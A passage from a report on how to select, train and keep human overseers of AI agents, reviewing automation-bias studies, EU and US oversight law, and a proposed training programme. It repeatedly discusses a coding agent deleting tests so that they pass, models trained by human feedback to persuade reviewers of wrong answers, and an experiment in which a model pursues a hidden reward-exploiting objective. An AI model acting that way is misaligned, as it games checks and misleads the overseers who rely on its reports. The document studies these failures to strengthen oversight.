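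A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI, which on some scans marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference. Experience can't be assigned at random, so in both studies the experienced readers may also have differed in talent or confidence.

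*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and co-authors in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a person. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice, which warnings about machines wouldn't necessarily correct.

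Motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found the bias had recruited online workers, who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. This is a loose comparison of a few studies, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment showed the bias even though they were experts doing a familiar job. Still, results from crowdworkers probably exaggerate how prone conscientious professionals are to automation bias.

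The damage also depends on how often the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial by the model's own developers, found that reviewers became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 32 observations, or 0.6% of those made with AI. In 12 of these (0.2%), the reviewer had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. These low rates are reassuring for patients, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers can resist the AI's errors. The percentages imply roughly 5,300 AI-assisted observations. If the model was wrong in 1% of them, for example, its errors misled reviewers almost a quarter of the time.

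### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The most encouraging evidence about experts comes from the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County that Green also cites. Call workers at the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse, and the tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. After the tool launched in August 2016, a software fault fed it some wrong data, so workers, who didn't know about the fault, sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown for 11,802 reports from this period.

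Workers often compensated for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated score, compared with around 30% of the others. Among the investigated reports in this range, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest reports as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers were right to investigate mislabelled reports less often, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. Some investigations of the mislabelled reports may have been justified, since the score was only one of the relevant facts and even the corrected score was a prediction.

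De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that workers could look up the original records, which were correct, and that many had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined the second explanation among 76 workers at the same hotline. The 11 senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool launched, investigated more often than newer colleagues and followed the score less closely. But the study found no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for wrong scores, though with only 11 senior workers it could have missed a moderate difference.

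This makes access to the original records the more likely explanation, but access alone can't be enough, since Dratsch's radiologists could see the whole image and still followed wrong suggestions. The order of work may also have mattered. Hotline workers spoke to the caller, looked up the family and entered what they had learned before the score appeared, so they could form their own view first. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. Nobody has tested this explanation at the hotline, but it fits the evidence that people make better use of an algorithm's answer when they commit to their own first.

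### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors were given sound recommendations, while the rest were given recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

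Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The errors affected half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the affected cases.

The course didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from good advice raising one group's scores. The same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all 60 participants.

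Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a change to the information doctors see, rather than to their training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different developers produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

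The trial suggests that a well-placed warning can improve the judgement of trained people, but it doesn't show how the doctors used the warning. When they saw a red light, they might have rechecked the patient's symptoms, or they might have trusted three machines over one. In the second case, they would be just as exposed to error when the light is wrongly green. A trial with deliberately wrong lights would help to distinguish these explanations.

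Medical students had similar trouble telling good advice from bad. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from AI than the remaining 94 did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether their answers had improved. Every student attended the lecture, so its effect is again unknown.

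An older experiment did vary the training. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor automated systems in a flight simulation, alone or in pairs, and taught some of them about automation bias and the errors it causes. The trained people followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation, but they missed just as many problems that it had failed to flag. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error. A deleted test is likely to be an unflagged problem, since nothing prompts the reviewer to look for it.

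### When overseers have to apply a norm

In these experiments, the researchers knew which diagnosis or rating was right. Overseers also have to judge whether a system is treating people fairly, and even those who know the subject well may not know what to do if it isn't.

Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from one of two AI systems, one that discriminated and one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Using the fair system made their choices less biased by gender, but their own biases still affected the results.

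In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. This is partly a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions". A recruiter may know a lot about hiring and still not see preventing discrimination as her job. She may also lack the information to notice discrimination, since a bias against women can be impossible to see without looking at many decisions together.

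A course on automation bias would address neither problem. The employer would have to state what counts as discrimination, show overseers the pattern across many decisions, and make clear that they may override the system even when doing so is worse for the company. The experiment is good evidence that appointing professionals isn't enough, but another trial would need to test whether such guidance works.

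### Answers that persuade reviewers

Reviewers face a further difficulty when developers use their approval to train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes models more accurate or just more convincing. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages, and computer programs written to solve set problems.

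After this kind of training, the models persuaded the reviewers more often but didn't get more of the tasks right. The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the passages and by 18.3% on the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the training rewarded any answer people approved, including wrong answers that looked right.

These models are now old, and reviewers with more time would probably have caught more errors. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that experience with one model carries over to the next. A reviewer may have learned that wrong programs tend to be short and badly organised. If her approvals then help to train a model that writes long, tidy programs that are wrong, that cue will mislead her. Running the program against a test she wrote herself is safer, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the program looks.

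### Finding a hidden objective

As well as judging single answers, someone interpreting unusual behaviour may have to work out why a model does many slightly odd things. In a 2025 exercise of this kind, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers to find it.

The objective involved reward models, programs that score a model's outputs during training. Marks and colleagues made up a list of flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the model about the flaws through invented documents and trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model then began to exploit others on the list that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. So the correct interpretation of its odd recipes was that it did whatever it had learned that reward models favour, not that it liked chocolate.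 The same cause explained many of its other quirks.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate a model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret.

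The result suggests that skilled investigators can explain a model's behaviour, given enough access. It is weaker evidence that access made the difference, because only one team worked without it and a different team might have succeeded without it. The exercise was also easier than a real case in one respect, because the training data contained the invented documents about reward models, and a team that searched for the right words could read about the flaws directly. If an agent learns to delete tests because deletion earned it a reward, the training data may contain no document about the habit.

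All the teams consisted of researchers, so the exercise can't show what their training contributed. Testing that would require giving the same access to people without the training. The exercise does show that poor access limits what expertise can achieve, and most overseers have poor access. An engineer who rents a coding agent is in the same position as the team that failed. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't run the main model.

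### Four things called training

When a company says it has trained its overseers, it could mean that they know the subject, have taken a general course on AI, have practised on the system's known failures, or have learned which of their own verdicts were wrong. Each teaches something different, and the experimental evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Kind of training | What it could teach in the deleted-test case | Evidence |
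|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Whether this test was sound and whether the software needed it | Very experienced radiologists resisted more wrong suggestions, but hotline workers' experience made no detectable difference |
| General AI literacy | That agents sometimes cheat and that their explanations can be wrong | Trained doctors still followed bad advice, with no untrained group for comparison; teaching people about automation bias reduced one kind of error in a flight simulation |
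| Practice on a system's known failures | What deleted, emptied or narrowed tests look like in this agent's transcripts | More checking in one small experiment on process control |
| Feedback on one's own errors | Which bad runs she approved and which good ones she flagged | Fewer misses in visual search, in combination with practice |

Practice on known failures has some direct experimental support. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later looked up significantly more information before accepting a diagnosis, but this did not reliably stop people from following a wrong one. They could look at the right evidence and still misinterpret it. Gaube and colleagues draw the same distinction between detecting a cue and understanding it.

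The best evidence on feedback comes from a different field, visual search, where Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues study how people look for a target in images, as airport screeners do with X-rays of luggage. People miss far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contain one than when half do. In work published in 2007, the researchers tried several ways to correct this that failed. They succeeded when they interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they had been right. Afterwards, people kept missing fewer of the rare targets even without feedback.

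The improvement came from people being more willing to say that a target was present. They didn't get better at telling targets from other objects, so false alarms rose along with hits. For an overseer of AI agents, that shift could be worthwhile when a missed failure would be serious and a false alarm wastes five minutes. But it wouldn't help a reviewer who sees an altered log and doesn't understand why it matters.

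Domain knowledge has the most support, though mostly from comparisons of people who already differed in experience. Practice and feedback have been tested in better-designed studies, but those experiments are old, small or unrelated to AI models. General AI literacy has the least support as a safeguard on its own, though it may still help reviewers know which failures to look for. Knowledge gaps also cause a good share of ordinary diagnostic mistakes, about as much as cognitive biases do according to Sánchez, who adds that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

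These kinds of training probably depend on one another. Feedback requires someone who knows which verdicts were wrong, and practice requires past failures that someone has already interpreted correctly. In the deleted-test case, both would need an engineer who can say whether the test was sound. No trial has compared all four kinds or measured which combination works best.

### Rare and unfamiliar failures

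Experimenters need enough failures to measure, so they make failures common. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions on 30% of images, and Qazi's doctors saw them on half the cases in their flawed set. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, designed a study around this problem with a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. By comparison, standard screening in the Swedish trial found cancer in about one woman in 200.

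High error rates in a study can distort results in both directions. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious and check more than they would at work, which makes oversight look better than it is. The study can also make oversight look worse, because participants who give in to wrong suggestions when a third of all suggestions are wrong would do much less harm with a tool that rarely errs. An overseer's hit rate in the laboratory is therefore not a reliable estimate of their hit rate in a job where one run in a thousand is bad.

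Studying such rare failures directly would take a long time. If one agent run in 1,000 is bad and a careful reading takes five minutes, a reviewer would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to meet 30 bad runs. Comparing trained with untrained people would take dozens of such reviewers. Researchers can save time by planting failures, but planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves, was meant to compare the two but couldn't, because the model that wrote its 140 briefs made no natural errors.

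Short experiments also leave little time for learned carelessness to develop. The doctors in Qazi's study worked for 75 minutes and knew that researchers would score them, whereas a reviewer may approve an agent's changes every day for months and lose skills she no longer uses. The hotline study is valuable partly because its workers made real decisions over many months.

Novel failures are even harder to study because researchers can only plant errors they have already thought of. They can test people on a type of failure that the training left out, which would at least show whether practice at spotting deleted tests helps someone notice a falsified log. But that failure would be new only to the participants, and the researchers would still have an answer to mark them against.

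Most of these experiments also didn't ask anyone to explain a system's behaviour. A radiologist who rejects a wrong rating doesn't have to decide whether the software misread the image, learned a bad shortcut or received a corrupted file. The hidden-objective exercise came closest, but its four teams knew they were looking for something, whereas an overseer looking at a deleted test doesn't know whether there is anything to find. No trial has yet measured whether training makes overseers more likely to choose the right explanation.

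## Appointing, training and keeping competent overseers

Organisations that use AI agents have to decide who will review the agents before better trials of training are available. In Europe, the law will soon require many organisations to appoint competent people, but they will have to work out for themselves how much competence is enough.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the law as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities that the design must support. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category, but the deleted test is still useful for seeing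 what the law leaves undefined about each ability.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | In the deleted-test case | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that agents sometimes delete tests, and notice that this one did | How many anomalies an overseer may miss |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that fifty good fixes don't vouch for the fifty-first | Whether awareness has to change what she does |
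| Correctly interpret the output | Work out what "all tests pass" means when one test has gone | Who decides which interpretation is correct |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Restore the test | When she ought to do so |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Suspend the agent's access | How quickly she has to act |

A provider complies by making these things possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", and doesn't have to show that a particular overseer can do them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and lets them organise their own resources. It doesn't specify a number of hours, an examination or a share of errors that an overseer has to catch.

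The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is stricter. Before a deployer acts on a match, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider a second check disproportionate, they can lift this requirement for police and border authorities, whose mistakes are the most likely to lead to a wrongful arrest.

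*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 mainly targets the risks that remain for overseers to handle after the Act's other safeguards, such as data governance, record keeping and cybersecurity. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty on automation bias looks hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a training slide mentions the bias, but can't easily tell whether a reviewer remembers it at the end of a long shift.

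The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law, has postponed these high-risk duties, though many guides still give August 2026 as their start date. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that keeps an old recruitment tool unchanged may therefore never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

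The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty in Article 4, which already applies and covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guidance, *AI literacy*, quotes the legal definition as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Organisations now only have to "take measures to support the development" of literacy, and they needn't guarantee any individual a specific level. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that a strict duty didn't suit every type of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

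This matters less for oversight than it may seem, because general AI literacy had the weakest experimental support of the kinds of overseer training, and the Omnibus leaves the duty in Article 26(2) unchanged. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so the Commission may yet explain what "necessary competence" means. Employers may wrongly treat a general literacy course as sufficient training for someone who oversees a high-risk system, though the literacy duty and the Article 26(2) duty are different.

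Under data protection law, a decision can count as automated even when a person takes part, if that person contributes too little. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture by a human doesn't take a decision outside this rule. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The rule may therefore apply even when a bank employee signs off on whatever the score suggests.

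The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. As in the EU, a reviewer who never disagrees with the system would raise doubts about whether their involvement is meaningful, but there is no numerical threshold.

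Leaving the level of competence open may be sensible, because a radiologist and a recruiter need different skills. But someone still has to set it for each job, and that is usually whoever would have to pay for a higher standard.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Laws on outside evaluators have the same gap. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. From 2028, developers of the most heavily trained models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models.

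That wording describes a firm's hiring record more than any individual's skill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does require the audit report to list the people involved, so readers can at least look them up. It also bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and redact the published report.

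These auditors check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and gave senior staff the power to carry it out, which they can often do without reading a transcript. Another part of the Act does require someone to interpret a model's behaviour. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To apply this definition, someone has to distinguish deception from a careless omission, as with the deleted test, but with much more at stake and a deadline to meet. The competence requirement for auditors doesn't cover the employee who makes that judgement.

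California has concentrated on who may call themselves an auditor. A law summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. People can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. The summary mentions no test of skill. A 2025 draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have had auditors declare which types of system they were qualified to audit and list their own qualifications. A separate law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations. According to a California State Senate press release, there will be requirements to ensure that these organisations have "appropriate expertise", but whoever writes the rules will have to define it.

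The independence provisions in AB 1405 became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, although it keeps a general ban on relationships that would impair their objectivity. Auditors who hope to join the company soon after the audit therefore have a reason to be lenient.

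European officials will have stronger powers than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had. For the systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can order access, make companies keep documents, inspect their premises and appoint independent experts to help. The investigators had to negotiate for nearly all of this.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could solve problems that a visitor can't. Someone who had been at OpenAI on 6 July, for example, could have asked for a copy of the agents' message board before the company replaced the system that held it. But evaluators who spend months alongside a team may start to share its assumptions, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation.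 The value of the pledges will depend on who picks and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

### Drill and expertise in Patriot crews

Armies have had to train overseers of dangerous automated systems for decades. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent much of his career working on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, described how badly this training can go in *Patriot Wars* (Center for a New American Security, 2017).

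The Patriot air defence system tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire at them with little human input. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the unit's radar. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

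Hawley argues that the Army had relied on rote drill, in which crews rehearse set responses until they are fast and make no mistakes. Drill suits tasks with a known right response, such as reloading a launcher, but supervising an automated system takes expertise, by which he means being able to judge an unclear situation, notice that the machine's classification doesn't fit it, and decide what to do. People develop this expertise through long and varied practice with feedback. Without that expertise, he warns, a crew that nominally controls an automated weapon is in practice part of a fully automatic one. After the accidents, he urged the Army to rethink the crews' role and the level of expertise it expected of them.

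The same difference would show among people who review coding agents. Drill can teach a reviewer to reject any change that deletes a test. She will then reject deletions reliably, but may approve a bug fix that leaves the test file alone and alters a setting so that the test never runs. An expert would ask why the bug fix had changed the settings.

Hawley's account comes from a single weapon system, and he had no comparison group of better-trained crews. Other things went wrong in 2003, including the identification signal that should have marked the Tornado as friendly. His distinction is still useful because organisations often make the mistake of training overseers on the cases where a rule already works and then relying on them for the cases where it doesn't. Lisanne Bainbridge noticed this in industrial control rooms in 1983. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow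 instructions and then kept them in the plant to provide intelligence.

### Skills that fade with disuse

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is best known for the related argument that people left to take over when automation fails lose their skills, because they have little to do on an ordinary day. When they do have to step in, the job probably calls for more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. More reliable automation gives them even less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

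She also saw that the problem would get worse over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and the company was relying on skills they had learned doing so. Their successors would never have done that job. Software companies face the same risk. An engineer who has written tests for fifteen years can see at a glance that a deletion makes no sense, but someone who has only ever approved an agent's tests may not.

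The most prominent evidence that this can happen with AI is a study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025). It covered four centres that began using an AI polyp-detection tool at the end of 2021. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors carried out *without* the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

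If the tool caused the drop, doctors lost a noticeable amount of skill or attention within weeks. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, in the three months after the tool arrived, compared with 795 before. Outside commentators suggested that this heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Doctors also found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations with the tool, below the earlier 28.4%. Loss of skill wouldn't obviously explain that, but tired doctors or a different mix of patients might. The study can't show whether doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas or were just less careful on days without the tool, and it didn't follow them long enough to establish whether they recovered. Its results are a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but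 weak evidence about how fast skills fade.

A 2014 experiment with airline pilots gives some indication of which skills fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. That is worrying for oversight, because those tasks resemble interpreting an agent's behaviour much more than moving the controls does. However, the sample was small, and the experiment didn't follow the same pilots over time.

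A simple precaution is to have overseers keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A reviewer of coding agents could fix some bugs and write some tests every week without AI help. She would also read some transcripts unaided, since a reviewer who always starts from an AI summary could lose her ability to read the transcripts themselves.

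### A training programme

No trial has tested a complete programme for training people to interpret AI behaviour. The programme below combines the better-supported methods with some that are only plausible. An employer could test it by starting half its reviewers a few months before the rest and comparing the two groups.

Appointing an overseer starts with a job description. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, people who had to oversee an AI grader wanted a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. For coding agents, a page or two could list which agents the reviewer oversees, what she can stop without asking, whom she calls at night, and which disputes over values she should pass on. It should also list what she isn't responsible for. If she reads 1% of the runs, nobody should later blame her for a failure in the other 99% unless she had reason to look there.

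Employers can select reviewers by testing candidates on a few old transcripts of unusual AI behaviour whose cause investigators have since established. Each candidate writes down at least two explanations for what the agent did and the evidence that would distinguish them, then receives a further log entry that contradicts the more obvious explanation. The employer can see who revises their view and who defends it. This is a better method than selecting by seniority or by who has time to spare, as employers tend to do. Few people will know both the software and how AI systems fail, so it may be easier to hire pairs in which one person knows each.

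The training material should come from the system that the reviewers will oversee. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. An organisation that wants a lasting collection of failures therefore has to copy the useful logs before they are deleted, subject to privacy law. The provider will know about other failures. The Omnibus now obliges an original provider to tell a company that takes over its legal role about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider had ruled out high-risk use. An ordinary customer could ask for the same information in its contract.

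The collection should also include innocent cases that look bad, such as an agent that deleted a test because a developer had asked it to in an earlier message. People who study only failures may learn to suspect everything. Each case should include the wrong explanations that reviewers at first found convincing and the evidence that ruled them out, because people learn little about how to judge new cases from a verdict alone.

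Once trainees know the main types of failure, their supervisor can mix failures with a known cause (seeded cases) into their ordinary work and tell them soon afterwards how they did. Feedback should cover how trainees explained a failure as well as whether they flagged it. For example, a trainee might correctly flag that an agent deleted a test but blame a vague prompt, even though the agent had also deleted tests when the prompt was clear. That trainee would choose the wrong remedy.

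Many real cases, unlike seeded ones, have no answer key, but reviewers can learn from them by reading together. In a weekly session, everyone could read the same passage alone, write down an interpretation and then compare it with the others'. The most junior person should speak first, because juniors tend to fall silent once a senior colleague has given a view. Some cases should be ones the team never solved, so that people get used to writing "we don't know". Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted to exchange views with other overseers, and these sessions would give reviewers a regular chance to do so.

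Trainees then work under supervision, much as junior doctors do. At first, a qualified reviewer reads every case the trainee reads, and only the reviewer's verdict counts. Trainees later gain powers in order of how serious a mistake would be. They can first approve routine changes alone, then suspend an agent, and finally recommend that a suspended agent get its access back.

A reviewer should qualify for a particular system and kind of decision by interpreting cases she hasn't seen. At least one case should involve a type of failure the course didn't cover, because a test of familiar failures alone would show only that she had learned the course material. Her qualification should lapse when the system changes enough to make her experience misleading. For instance, a reviewer who had learned to read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning would need to learn that she can infer less from what GPT-6 Astra's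 reasoning leaves out. A long absence, or a year in which she saw hardly any real failures, is also a good reason to requalify.

### Time, authority and independence

Even a well-trained reviewer will fail if she has 15 seconds per case. At the invented company with 10,000 agent runs a day, reviewing the 100 runs that the filter flags and ten others chosen at random takes about nine hours a day, at five minutes each. If two runs a day look serious, and two people each spend an hour on each of them, the total rises to about 13 hours a day, or 92 a week if the agents also work at weekends. If each reviewer reads for 20 hours a week and spends the rest of her time on investigations, feedback, joint sessions and her own engineering, the company needs five reviewers, and more to cover holidays.

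A company could employ fewer overseers by having them read all day, but they would probably read less well. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when they watch a source on which very little happens. Shorter sessions with other work in between cost more in salaries, and the company should include that cost when it decides whether an agent is worth using.

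Article 26 lists authority alongside competence. An organisation can test whether its reviewers have that authority by checking whether any of them has ever delayed a release. If none has, either the agents are excellent or the reviewers don't believe they are allowed to delay one. It helps to let reviewers suspend an agent on their own judgement and to require any manager who reverses a suspension to give reasons in writing. Recruiters in the European Commission experiment followed discriminatory recommendations, which suggests that reviewers also need explicit permission to put safety or fairness ahead of the company's short-term interests.

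Independence is harder to arrange inside a company. A reviewer's pay and promotion should at least not depend on the team whose agent she reviews, and she needs someone outside that team to take disagreements to. Outsiders have less to fear from any one manager, but they often know less about the system and may want the company to hire them again. Using both seems better than relying on either, with insiders handling daily review and outsiders rereading a sample and investigating the worst incidents.

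### Keeping good people

Oversight can be dull, and it can feel like a demotion to someone who used to do the work herself. Faas and colleagues connect their workshop findings to a model from organisational psychology, in which good work is stimulating, lets people master something, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Spending all day approving an agent's output falls short on most of these criteria. Workshop participants wanted to contribute something meaningful, for instance by settling borderline cases fairly. Employers should care about this even if job satisfaction doesn't concern them, because reviewers miss things when they are bored, and the good ones can find other jobs.

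One way to keep skilled overseers is to make oversight a senior role with its own career path and the authority to write the review criteria, investigate incidents and block a release. If ambitious people see the role as a punishment, the organisation will lose its best overseers just as they become useful.

Johann Laux proposes rotating auditors but acknowledges that people may move on just as they become good at the work. An organisation could reduce this problem by moving reviewers between teams and products while keeping them in the profession. Reviewers would then know each system less well, which is one reason to have them requalify after each move.

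Outside evaluators may be in particularly short supply. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or the necessary independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now, and suggests that companies which already audit cybersecurity or algorithms might acquire the expertise by 2028. The forecast comes from lawyers who sell advice on the law, but their reasoning is plausible. The Hugging Face inquiry gives a more direct sense of scale, since three people from two small nonprofits examined an incident involving about 1,200 agents.

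None of this measures the shortage. Job advertisements from evaluators such as METR show that they want more staff, but it would be more useful to know how many applicants can interpret an unfamiliar transcript well. If employers tested applicants on old cases, they could publish the results without naming anyone.

Competent overseers could become scarce if agents take over the junior work through which people learn. Hospitals train registrars on routine scans, and software teams train new engineers on small bugs. An employer that hands all of this work to AI saves money today, but in ten years it will need overseers who know the work as well as today's seniors do. It may have to pay people to do some tasks by hand just for practice. A single firm has little incentive to do this if its competitors can hire the people it trains. Professional bodies or regulators could share the cost, as they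 do for doctors' training in many countries.

### Credentials without skill

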